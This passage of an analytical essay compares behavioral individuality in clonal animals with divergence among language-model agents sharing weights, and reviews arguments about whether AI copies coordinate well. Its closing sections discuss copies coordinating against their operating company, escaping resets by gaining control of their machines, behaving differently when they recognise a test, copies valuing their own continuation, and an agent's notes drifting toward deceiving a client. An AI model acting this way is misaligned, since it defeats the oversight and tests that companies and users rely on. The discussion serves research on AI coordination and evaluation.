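The heritability results fit bet-hedging better. Across six locations, heritability was lower where the predicted benefit of bet-hedging was greater (r = −0.90, p = 0.011). Much of this correlation came from Florida, the only site where heritability was clearly above zero, and without it the correlation was −0.75 and no longer significant. Florida flies had heritable preferences, as tracking requires, but also a stable average preference, which the researchers had taken as a sign of bet-hedging.

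The team also predicted that flies would vary more in places that favor bet-hedging. They did not. The correlation across seven locations was −0.04.

That last test, on the amount of variation, gives the most direct comparison of the three between bet-hedging and useless noise, and it provided no support for bet-hedging. The other two tests, for a steady average and low heritability, compare bet-hedging with tracking. Useless noise would be expected to pass them too, since selection can't shift a population whose differences are not inherited. The lack of support isn't decisive, because seven sites is a small sample and the predicted benefit at most places in the country was within 1 percent in either direction.

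Akhund-Zade and colleagues say that their work provides all six categories of evidence that the biologist Andrew Simons proposed for bet-hedging, which range from a candidate trait to a quantitative match between fitness and environmental change. But the evidence for the later categories relies heavily on the simulation. The researchers measured how temperature affects development and lifespan, but not whether more varied flies leave more descendants over several years of changing weather.

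Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021), in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, link serotonin to how much flies vary in their light preferences. Bet-hedging needs some way to adjust this variation, and serotonin could provide it. But serotonin could equally affect the variation without selection ever having favored more of it.

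A fly might also hedge against changing conditions if its preference drifts over time. It does not stay at one extreme for life, so conditions may suit it at some point. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* describes models in which some real patterns of environmental change favor drift, possibly for reasons distinct from population-level bet-hedging.

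Bet-hedging is still only a suggestion for mollies. Laskowski and colleagues think it might be especially relevant to a clonal fish, because mothers cannot produce varied young by reshuffling genes. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test whether more varied broods do better.

### A benefit from divided labor

Variation could also benefit a group because different animals do different work at the same time. If specialists improve with practice, the group also becomes more efficient.

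*The Weak Worker Hypothesis* (2025) describes improved work flow and efficiency as key benefits of specialization in social insects. There is less evidence that variation in thresholds causes these benefits. *Ants in a Labyrinth* (2011) noted that direct evidence linking a wide range of thresholds to colony fitness was lacking, and mentioned an exception to the rule that specialists work more efficiently.

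The experiments on clonal raider ants do not fill this gap, because division of labor increased along with group size. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* has the same problem. It reports that colonies of eight made more stinging attempts than colonies of four, which is expected from twice as many ants.

Psalti, Gohlke and Libbrecht (2021), in *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants*, assembled small colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, and found that mixing workers from three source colonies benefited brood production. Because they changed diversity directly, this is better evidence that diversity can help a colony. But workers from different colonies differ in their genes and early conditions, so the result does not show that the smaller differences between clones have the same effect, or that division of labor was responsible.

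This explanation also can't account for individuality in flies, worms or mollies that live alone in experiments, unless those species benefit from variation in some group setting that researchers have yet to identify. According to *Mutualism and division of labour* (2025), division of labor can emerge spontaneously or through coercion, and does not automatically improve fitness.

### Telling the explanations apart

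All three explanations could be partly right. Noise may make two clones different, a changing environment may stop selection from removing the difference, and a colony may use it. Experiments can test whether the variation brings a benefit, and under which conditions.

Bet-hedging has no benefit in a constant environment, while division of labor should still have one. Akhund-Zade and colleagues found that fly lines differ in how widely their members' temperature preferences vary. To test for bet-hedging, researchers could take a varied line and a uniform line with the same average preference, and keep them either at a steady temperature or at one that swings over several generations. If the variation is bet-hedging, the varied line should do better only when the temperature swings, and if it is useless noise, the varied line should have no advantage in either setting. Because natural advantages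 are 1 percent or less, the experiment would need very large populations or harsher swings than flies normally face. Harsher swings would show that bet-hedging can work, but not that it works in the wild.

In ants, researchers could measure how readily individual clones respond to a task, then assemble colonies of equal size, some from similar workers and others from varied ones, and give every colony the same food and number of larvae. If the varied colonies raised more young under steady conditions, the differences among their workers would be useful for the work itself. The researchers would have to measure the workers again at the end, because similar ants might have developed new differences during the experiment.

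## Language-model agents that run on the same weights

Copies of an AI model can be exactly identical, whereas even the closest animal clones differ by a few mutations. An operator can load the same file of trained parameters, called weights, onto any number of machines, and each running copy is an instance. In the experiments below, instances control agents. A program repeatedly sends the model a text (the prompt) that describes an agent's situation, then carries out the action in the model's reply. An agent may also have a memory, usually notes the model wrote at earlier steps, which the program adds to the next prompt.

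### Why the outputs diverge

Instances with the same weights often produce different text because they receive different inputs. For example, an agent in a crowded place gets a different prompt from one that is alone. Stored memory is also an input, but an agent carries it from one situation to the next.

Random sampling makes outputs differ even when the inputs are the same. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 at 0.7, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. At zero, the software always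 takes the most likely token, so in theory the output never varies, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

The chance that two instances choose different tokens at some point grows with the length of the text. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, two instances choose the same token with probability 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98. After 50 independent choices of this kind, their texts are still identical with probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, and after 200 with probability 0.02. Once the texts differ, each instance continues from a different text, so their later probabilities differ as well.

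Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds down at each step, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. When a server processes many requests together, the order of addition may depend on how many there are. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason why most language-model services give varying answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a related cause that can affect even a request that runs alone. When the server reuses earlier computations, it changes how many tokens the model processes at once.

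Rounding errors matter most when no token is much more probable than the rest. A small error e in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)e, which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. This fits the measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), where numerical noise significantly affected probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1.

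Engineers can remove both kinds of randomness. They can make the random draws repeatable, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that produces outputs identical to the last bit, regardless of how the server groups requests. Instances with the same weights and the same inputs would then never diverge. Biologists cannot remove developmental noise in this way.

### From divergence to individuality

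Two instances can answer one question differently without being individuals, just as two flies can turn different ways at one fork without having different preferences. If neither instance keeps a record, their next answers come from the same probabilities as before, and their repeatability (R) would be zero. A chance difference lasts only if something stores it. For example, an agent that happens to write in its memory that it is exploring the north gets that note back at every later step and will probably keep going north, while an agent with a different note goes elsewhere.

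Researchers can find out where a lasting difference is stored, because they can take an agent apart in a way that is impossible with an animal:

1. They copy two agents and give the copies the same tasks several times. If the agents differ no more from each other than each does from itself, there is no individuality to explain.
2. They reset both agents by deleting their memories, while keeping their names, prompts and positions. If the difference disappears, it depended on memory. If it remains, it came from something the researchers supplied.
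3. They swap the memories. If the behavior moves with the memory, the memory is enough to produce it in another agent.

Even a successful swap shows only where the difference is stored. To learn how it arose, researchers can rerun the whole simulation several times from the same start. If the same agent takes the same role every time, its name or starting position probably determined the role. If a different agent takes the role in each run, chance events determined who got it.

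*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this full set of tests. The team ran 50 agents on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. The agents had no task, but each had a memory and a persona, a fixed description of a character. The team ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. At set times, they copied every agent and tested the copies outside the simulation, so the tests could not affect the agents' later behavior.

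For the swap, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world. They combined its memory with the personas of ordinary agents, and its persona with their memories, and scored the resulting agents on 105 personality measures. Across twenty pairs, giving an ordinary agent either the authoritarian agent's memory or its persona moved it about 60 percent of the way toward that agent, with memory having a slightly larger effect (p = 0.02).

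So a memory can carry much of an agent's measured character. The swap doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that experience alone can change an agent's behavior, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memory under its own persona, and the memory probably repeats part of that persona. This could also explain why two effects of 60 percent add up to more than 100 percent. All twenty recipients also had the same donor, and another donor's memory might have had a weaker effect.

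A stricter test would swap memories between agents with the same persona. The ten runs already contain such agents, because each persona has ten copies with different histories.

The team also swapped two agents' memories and conversation records and restarted their world. From its next turn, an agent behaved like the one whose records it had received. This test is more natural than a questionnaire, but some of the effect may come from the model simply continuing the conversation it was given.

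The repeated runs provide evidence that the starting conditions shaped the agents' relationships. In every run, the agents first contacted many others, then settled into a few lasting pairs. The number of lasting pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten runs was 2.7 times the number expected from how many lasting partners each agent had. Similar personalities did not explain who paired up, but the emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact helped predict it. The recurrence was detectable only in the main set-up, not with other personas or models.

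### Agents that start almost alike

The personas in that experiment made the agents different from the start. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) instead examines whether individuality can arise among agents with no persona or memories. The same team later placed similar agents around a simulated bar in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) and *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also report that agents became more distinct or specialized over time, although their agents were less alike at the start.

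| Experiment | Model | Agents and duration | Differences at the start | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty grid, Takata and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 for 100 steps | Name and position | Agents that could not exchange messages |
| Bar, Takata and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 for 1,000 steps, ten runs | Name and position | A library instead of a bar |
| OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues | Four different models | 6 for about 12 weeks | Model, name and date of launch | No control group |
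| Village, Ji and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 for 30 rounds, five runs per condition | Name, preferences, moral bias and family ties | Unequal skills, simpler agents and other models |

In none of the four does the evidence for individuality or specialization include a reset or a swap of memories.

In the 2024 experiment, ten agents on an empty grid could move one square at a time, store a summary of events, and exchange messages with agents up to five squares away. The team gave each agent a Myers-Briggs test, a set of 93 questions that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or scales. At the start, nine agents were typed as INFJ and one as INTJ. After 100 steps, the agents had five types among them, none of which was INFJ or INTJ.

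The five types are weaker evidence of individuality than they may seem. The agents started close to the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a few changed answers could change a letter. All ten final types ended in J, which leaves eight possible types. If each agent's other three letters had been chosen by coin toss, the ten agents would have had 5.9 different types on average.

Testing the agents only at the start and the end also can't show whether an agent would get the same type twice in a row. Random variation in the test may have been small at the start, because eight of the agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions, but it could have grown once their memories contained more text. The other two agents answered slightly differently before the first step, when the agents differed only in their names and coordinates, so a different number in the prompt can be enough to shift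 an answer.

The team repeated the simulation with different message ranges, ten times each. Agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that could not, which suggests that conversation contributed to the differences. However, ENTJ was the most common type in every condition, including the one without messages, so much of the change from the original INFJ seems not to depend on conversation. Perhaps the model's answers change whenever the prompt contains a memory, regardless of its content.

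Agents that had met others also issued more commands to stay in place. Two of them started only after they joined a group, so this behavior may reflect an agent's current situation more than a lasting trait.

The El Farol problem concerns a bar that is enjoyable only while fewer than 60 percent of the population is there. In the 2025 version, the agents' prompts described the bar and, for those inside, included whether it was comfortable, but gave them no goal. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above the threshold of 12 agents.

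The researchers say that Agent 18 developed an altruistic role. The agent left when the bar was crowded and sent messages about making space for others. The evidence comes from one run, and some agent among twenty was bound to leave more often than the rest. Suppose each agent has an even chance of leaving whenever the bar gets crowded. The chance that a given agent leaves five times in a row is 1/32, but the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 47 percent.

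Other results from the bar suggest that behavior depended on the situation. Agents inside chose to stay in 76.5 percent of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 percent when it was crowded. The same agent sent invitations on its way to the bar, wrote about waiting when it was outside with a group, and expressed excitement once inside. Agents that remained after the bar filled up had already been there longer than those that left (p < 0.01). Behavior was therefore associated with recent history, but this does not show that the same agents would stay on another occasion.

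Swapping memories between agents would have been easy because, apart from its name, its position and any new messages, an agent carried only a memory of up to 280 characters from one step to the next. If Agent 18's role was real and stored in its memory, pasting that memory into another agent's prompt should have transferred the role.

### OpenLife

The agents in OpenLife had much richer histories. They had internet access, kept long-term memories and rewrote the files that described who they were. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B. One agent wrote essays, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

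To test whether the agents became easier to tell apart, Masumori and colleagues converted their texts into points in a 768-dimensional space, where texts with similar content lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score. For each text, a is the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and b is the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

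If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near zero means that an agent's texts are about as close to another agent's texts as to each other. For texts the agents produced without an incoming message, the average score rose from near zero in early April 2026 to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The average score for messages in their shared chat remained near zero.

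Most of the comparisons were between agents on different models, so the rise is not evidence that same-weight instances diverge. A fixed difference between models can't by itself explain a growing score, but different models may also develop differently in the same conditions. The data contain two fairer comparisons, between the two Claude agents and between the two Gemini agents, although the agents in each pair still had different names and histories.

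The researchers also changed the system while it ran, and they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of those changes from spontaneous change. In late April, for example, they removed instructions that described each agent as a personal assistant without goals of its own. They describe the score as a measure of the agents' concerns and behavior, not of stable personality. An agent with a music project will write about music, but it might respond to an unfamiliar task just as the essay writer would.

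### Division of labor with built-in rules

Ji and colleagues report something closer to division of labor. Their agents lived in a simulated village and made three kinds of goods. All the agents started with equal skills, but their average "lock-in" score rose to 0.972 out of 1. The researchers interpret this as stable specialization without central coordination.

Two built-in features can explain that number. The researchers gave each agent random preferences for the three goods and stated them in its prompt. They also included a learning rule:

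skill in the next round = current skill + share of labor spent on that good

The lock-in score is the cosine similarity between an agent's preferences and its skills, which is 1 when the two are in the same proportions. An agent with preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and starting skills of 2, 2 and 2 has a score of 0.85. If it divides its labor in proportion to its preferences, its skills after 30 rounds are 20, 11 and 5, and its score is 0.997, whether or not other agents are present.

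A high score also doesn't require agents to do different work. If all 18 agents had the same preferences and followed them, they would all score close to 1 while doing the same mix of tasks. (One passage in the study describes the score as comparing skills with labor instead of preferences. An agent that kept the same mix of labor for 30 rounds would still score close to 1, for the same reason.)

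The score also starts high, averaging about 0.83 when skills are equal and preferences are drawn as in the study. Runs with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite ended at 0.833, so those agents may hardly have specialized. The published scores and several other measures for GPT-4o-mini match those for DeepSeek-V3 to three decimals, so it is unclear whether they are a separate result.

Agents without the study's modules for emotion, ethics and social identity scored 0.979, so lock-in did not depend on these modules. Removing the preferences from the prompts or switching off the learning rule would be a more informative control.

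In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) simulated five agents, at first without a language model. The agents moved between four states: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. Each agent had needs that changed at random, and a built-in positive-feedback rule made it more likely to re-enter a state that had fit its needs. With the rule on, identical agents settled into different dominant states. When Liu switched the rule off, no agent settled into a dominant state in 30 runs of 600 steps. Making the rule stronger increased the differences between agents up to a plateau.

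The simulation shows that chance and positive feedback can be enough to make identical agents differ. It does not show that the agents need a society to do so, although social comparison is central to the proposal. In the equations, each agent records the group's average behavior, but this record does not affect what the agent does next.

Liu then gave the resulting profiles to DeepSeek-Chat and interviewed the model in the role of each agent. The differentiated agents described themselves more distinctly than the controls did, as expected, since their prompts already contained distinct profiles. In group discussions, the others tended to name the same agent as the one they agreed with least. The interviews show that the model can express differences it is given, but they don't show that it developed any of its own.

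Many practical systems assign roles directly. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams of agents solving mathematics problems with and without assigned roles. In all three models tested, every agent asserted its own final answer in at most 12 percent of first rounds with roles and at least 84.6 percent without them. However, the version without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, so the increase may not be due entirely to removing the roles.

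A role name alone may have little effect. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was nearly equally accurate on data tasks whichever professional title it was given, and no more accurate than with no title. This result doesn't show whether agents with different titles would choose different work.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports the most ant-like division of labor. Seven agents played Cleanup, a game in which some players have to clean so that apples can grow for everyone. The agents had no role labels, but three collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved. However, the study refers to seven adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. If each agent had its own adapter, the agents no longer ran on the same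 weights after training.

### How alike instances remain

The main groups in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?: Behavioral Differentiation Without Role Assignment* (El Kandoussi, 2026) mixed seven different models, so their results are not evidence about copies. The agents in these groups discussed a fictional project, such as a food delivery app, under neutral names like Agent-A. Two other language models checked each message for five behaviors, including leading, agreeing and making small talk, and El Kandoussi compared the resulting profiles. The profiles were more alike in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85, than in the mixed groups, where the average was 0.56.

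The copies were thus much more alike than the different models were. The gap between 0.85 and 1 may not reflect any real difference among the copies. If every copy had a 40 percent chance of showing one of the behaviors in any message and a 20 percent chance of showing each of the other four, chance alone would reduce the average similarity to about 0.8 with eleven messages per agent, roughly the number in a normal run.

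When the mixed groups received an empty system prompt, without the agents' own names or a list of the other participants, the similarity between agents rose to 0.89. Even different models can therefore behave alike in this set-up if the system prompt doesn't identify them.

El Kandoussi also included a model that had gone out of service and returned only error messages. The other agents sometimes responded to its absence, as ants in the fixed-threshold model would if some foragers disappeared. The main series had 13 such responses, in 6 of 21 runs. In eight of them, agents only noted the absence; in two they took over the missing agent's work, and in three they redistributed it. None of the groups of copies had a failed member, so the study can't show whether same-weight instances compensate for one another.

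Communication can make instances more alike. El Kandoussi cites 2025 work by Ashery and colleagues in which populations of agents running on a single model spontaneously converged on shared naming conventions. Alisch and colleagues note that these populations also developed new collective biases.

In the 2024 experiment, agents on an empty grid began to mention caves, hills, trees and treasure, and these inventions spread among agents within message range. By step 100, one agent had described all ten in its memory as an alliance searching for hidden treasure. Hashtags also spread from one agent to its neighbors, and then to an agent that joined them later. Messages became similar within groups, while memories stayed more varied. In OpenLife, too, the agents were easier to tell apart by what they produced on their own than by their shared chat.

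Instances can also share a bias without communicating, because the bias comes from the weights. In the grid, Llama 2 mostly chose to move right or up and rarely left or down, and this pattern hardly changed when the agents could not communicate. Individual fruit flies, by contrast, have strong preferences for left or right, but these almost balance out on average.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, likewise describes agents that run on the same model as having highly similar reasoning abilities. This is a general description, not a measurement of how often the agents make the same mistakes. Instances with the same weights should still often fail on the same questions, which limits the value of asking several of them.

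Suppose a model answers 95 percent of easy questions correctly and 25 percent of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. One instance is right 60 percent of the time. If errors were independent of the question, a majority vote of three instances would raise this to 65 percent. But the same questions are hard for all three, so the majority is right on 99 percent of easy questions and only 16 percent of hard ones. That is 57 percent overall, slightly worse than a single instance, even though random sampling makes the three disagree on many questions.

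## What the animal findings imply for copies of one AI system

Clonal animals come to differ from one another, and so can instances of one model once they have different prompts or memories. This divergence could undermine an older argument that many copies of one AI system would coordinate unusually well because they share goals and ways of thinking. But ants with the same genes also divide their work, so some kinds of divergence might make a group of copies more effective.

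### The argument that copies coordinate well

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) discussed emulations, software models that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work and would be as easy to copy as any other program. He expected competition to favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The summary of a talk he gave that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies the idea to intelligent programs in general and compares the groups to social insects.

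The argument does not assume that copies stay alike. Shulman accepts that experience might change their values, and proposes a routine to prevent it:

1. Save an emulation in a state in which it has the desired motives.
2. Test copies of that state in staged situations, and inspect their software, until their loyalties are clear.
3. Put further copies to work.
4. Delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one.

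Any number of copies could then act on the same motives and cooperate even where no law required it. They could staff a whole army, police force and bureaucracy. Shulman thinks such a government could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

The copies would have to accept deletion. Some people already hold views that would allow this. If they care about psychological similarity, they might regard being replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. Accepting deletion could be easier for AI systems if developers can train them without a wish to survive.

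Nick Bostrom included a shorter version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, he lists well-aligned goals among the benefits of duplicating digital minds, and adds that some kinds could share memories. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a paper listed as forthcoming in 2025, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. This depends on the word "reliably", because a million copies would form a voting bloc only if they kept supporting the same cause whatever each of them experienced.

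The economist Robin Hanson replied to the original paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks the paper treats values as a small file that every part of a large system could easily share. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from the rest of it, and copies that adapt to different work may change in both skills and values. Finding and removing those changes could take a lot of resources. Hanson also expects property rights, contracts and trade to deliver most of the gains from coordination with fewer resources. He concedes that copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate "a bit better", but sees no reason for that advantage to extend to a whole civilization.

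### Dividing work without assigned roles

Being identical is a handicap when a group has to split up. Suppose there are two jobs, and two copies each choose one without communicating. If nothing distinguishes the copies, each chooses the first job with the same probability, p, so

chance of choosing the same job = p² + (1 − p)²

chance of choosing different jobs = 2p(1 − p)

If two copies choose independently between two jobs, and each picks the first job with probability p = 0.9, they choose different jobs only 18 percent of the time. Even at p = 0.5, where a split is most likely, they choose different jobs only half the time. Copies are therefore bad at sharing out tasks unless something distinguishes them, but good at problems where everyone has to make the same choice, such as picking a meeting place.

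The differences among ant workers can be small, and nobody has to design them. In the fixed-threshold model, lasting roles need workers that already differ slightly and a shared signal that weakens as they work. A group of AI agents could have both. For example, several agents might maintain a piece of software and pick bugs from one list. The list is the signal, since every agent can see it and fixing a bug shortens it. The differences can come from memory. An agent that fixed a payment bug yesterday has notes that make the next one easier. If agents tend to pick the kinds of bugs they know, this creates positive feedback, because each payment bug the agent fixes makes it more likely to take the next. The others will no longer find payment bugs on the list and will work on something else.

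Many groups of AI agents lack either shared work or memory that carries over between tasks. If each agent serves its own customer, no agent's work reduces what the others have to do. If the agents share a list of bugs but start each one with no memory of earlier ones, which agent fixes which bug is random each day, and no lasting roles develop.

Whether copies specialize also depends on how they differ. In the simulations by Ulrich and colleagues, each ant has a separate threshold for each task, so an ant that is quick to forage may be slow to nurse. If one agent's prompt made it more likely to take on every task, the group would have busy and idle members instead of specialists.

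An operator can also number ten agents from 0 to 9 and tell each to take the bugs whose number ends in its digit. This splits the work perfectly without any difference in the agents' dispositions, which no ant colony can do. But if one agent crashes, a tenth of the bugs stay unfixed, whereas a group that worked like the ant model would adjust by itself. The ant findings are therefore most relevant to groups that have to cope with failures or changing workloads, although it is still unclear whether same-weight instances would fill such gaps.

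### Different roles and different interests

A nurse and a forager do different work, but both benefit when the colony raises more young. Kin selection favors helping a relative when the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Clonal raider ants have a relatedness of 0.996, so an ant that gives up one offspring benefits if its nestmates raise just over 1.004 more as a result. Ordinary siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, would have to raise more than two.

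The ants have this common interest because of their shared descent, and they would have it even if they all did the same job. The threshold model doesn't explain it, because the simulated ants have thresholds but no interests. So the ants show that individuals can have different roles and still share interests, but not that dividing work creates shared interests.

The reasoning from kinship doesn't carry over to two instances with exactly the same weights, because weights do not have offspring. Instances share interests only to the extent that training gave them goals that hold across contexts. Those goals must also be compatible. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies will be in conflict when there is only enough computing power for one. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* makes this objection, pointing out that copies who all believed that "the individual is paramount"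 would make a poor superorganism.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AIs with nearly identical goals are rivals. Millidge reports the worry that AIs will replicate so quickly that competition eliminates whatever goals their developers gave them and leaves them all maximizing power, resources and reproduction.

Shulman has a partial answer. Suppose emulation A cares only, and equally, about its own future copies, B and C. A will then want B and C to care equally about each other, even though A has no such concern for copies of its own ancestor. A could train them to do so before they start work. With AI systems, the developer would probably make that choice, and it would have to be deliberate, because copying a selfish system produces more selfish systems.

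Prompts can also give instances opposing aims. Suppose one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. If training made the model loyal to whoever instructs it, both copies have the same general goal, and each pursues it by negotiating against the other. If training instead gave the model preferences about how the world should turn out, the copies may have a reason to work together against both clients.

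Researchers could test whether copies are loyal to one another by having them negotiate with each other and with a different model of similar skill. In half of each set of trials, the researchers would tell the negotiator that it faced a copy of itself. If negotiators conceded more when told this, whether or not it was true, that would be evidence of loyalty to copies. If they conceded more to real copies even when they didn't know they faced one, similar ways of thinking would be a more likely explanation.

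In the OpenLife experiment, the share of messages that agents sent on their own initiative rose steeply after Masumori and colleagues stopped telling them to have no independent goals and described them as artificial life living in the real world. Other changes to the system may have contributed, but the researchers think the new wording plausibly drove much of the rise. If so, copies with identical weights can't be relied on to have the same aims when their prompts differ. The result is weaker evidence about whether the weights also contain deeper goals that prompts don't change.

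### Predicting one copy from another

Shulman's routine depends on testing some copies to learn about others. The inbred flies show one limit of this method, since one fly's preference for left turns doesn't predict its sister's. Testing one clone gives information about what all the clones share, but not about what happened only to another clone.

Suppose the situation contributes 5 units of the variance in some behavior of an AI system's instances, each instance's own memory contributes 3, and random sampling contributes 2. If two instances with unrelated memories face the same series of situations, the correlation between their behavior is 5/10 = 0.5. If one instance faces each situation twice, with its memory restored in between, the correlation between its first and second responses is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Two different instances can also reach 0.8 if the operator copies the memory along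 with the weights.

How well one copy predicts another depends on what kind of copy it is. A comment in the forum discussion *agis as collectives* distinguishes several degrees of sameness between agents that consist of a network and a memory. Two agents can be identical in every bit, one can be a later state of the other, their memories can have branched from a common earlier one, or they can have the same network but no memory in common. More distantly, one agent's network can come from further training of the other's. A company that tests a fresh instance and then deploys another for three months is assuming that the deployed instance, with three months of memories, will still behave like a fresh one.

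Running many tests helps predict behavior only in situations that resemble the tests. If 1,000 copies pass a loyalty test without a failure, the true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 deployed copies that each faced the situation once would produce about 300 failures. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a million passes would be weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

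Masumori and colleagues report that the OpenLife agent liv accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Testers who never sent such an email would have missed this weakness. Once they know about it, they have good reason to suspect that other instances of the same model share it. An attacker can likewise infer that a message that works on one copy will probably work on many.

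### Where clones and instances differ

Animals and AI systems differ in ways that limit the comparison. Some differences make coordination easier among AI copies than among genetically identical animals, while others make it harder or less useful.

| | Clonal animals | Instances of one model | Effect on coordination among copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where differences lie | Partly in bodies and brains | In prompts and memories, unless developers train instances separately | Easier to remove differences, but also easier for outsiders to create them |
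| After divergence | Nobody can restore an earlier state | Operators can reset an instance or copy an experienced one | Helps, but a reset deletes experience |
| Pooling experience | Through behavior and signals | Through exchanged notes or copied memories | Helps with facts, less with skills from separate training |
| Who decides roles | No one | A designer can | Helps, as long as the assigned roles fit the work |
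| Shared errors | Common tendencies, with some bodily variation | The same weights, so often the same mistakes | Makes copies predictable but poor at correcting one another |

How much resetting slows an agent down depends on the job. If an agent needs two hours to learn the current state of a project and the operator resets it every eight hours, it spends a quarter of its time catching up. Shulman suggests saving a new state after the agent has learned the project and making copies from that, which works until the project changes. For some jobs, forgetting is an advantage. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else.

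Merging instances is harder than resetting them. Hanson objects that there may be no easy way to combine emulations that have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their skills. A single version that does best on average could then be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Language-model agents avoid part of this problem because they keep much of what they learn as text. When one OpenLife agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for paid work, the warning reached the other agents, so they did not each have to discover the fraud themselves. The objection is stronger for agents with separately trained weights, because copying text between them does not combine their weights.

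Resetting or merging copies does not remove the errors they share, because every new copy inherits any errors in the saved state. AI Impacts lists people's ability to identify one another's incorrect suggestions as one benefit of human groups. Copies with the same weights can do this when the errors come from random sampling or from one agent's notes, but they are much less likely to catch an error that they all tend to make. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast system could get some of the benefits of a varied group by trying different approaches at different times. Giving copies different instructions might do the same, although it varies how they approach a problem while leaving their weights unchanged.

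### Whether divergence weakens coordination

The best reason to think that divergence weakens coordination is that what an agent learns from months on one project makes it both more valuable and less like other copies. A group can reset its members often to keep them uniform, or let them accumulate knowledge and diverge. Diverging copies could disagree even if they all kept the same goals, because copies that have seen different evidence may reach different conclusions about what to do.

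Copies may also be unable to tell how far the others have drifted. An instance might know that another has the same weights without knowing what is in its memory, or whether an outsider has planted something there. The OpenLife agents had a similar problem, because they needed to recognize one another as the same agents over time. Masumori and colleagues describe a system in which established agents vouch for others by signing fingerprints of their memories. Most of these agents ran on different models, so this isn't evidence that copies would distrust one another. But checking weights alone would not have solved the problem, since an agent's memory can change while its weights stay the same.

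This argument shows that copies lose some of their special advantage as they diverge, but not that they stop coordinating. Hanson argues against Shulman that coordination may not require many shared values, since people with quite different values run companies together. If he is right, the copies' original similarity matters less than Shulman thought, and losing some of it does less harm.

There is also a good case that divergence leaves coordination intact or improves it. Ants coordinate partly through their differences. Many of the differences between AI agents are in text that an operator can read, edit or delete, while the weights stay the same. A group could let its members specialize in what they know and periodically reset whatever affects their loyalties.

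That last step assumes that someone can separate the two. An agent's notes on a difficult client may contain facts about the client and also show a growing willingness to deceive him, perhaps in the same sentence. The ant findings don't help here, because the ants' common interest comes from descent and doesn't depend on what they learn while foraging.

A company that wants its agents to work together can undo their divergence by restoring their saved states every night. Copies that wanted to coordinate against the company could not count on these resets unless they had gained control of the machines they run on. The resets might even delete the messages and memories their plan depended on. Divergence is therefore a bigger obstacle to coordination the company forbids than to coordination it wants.

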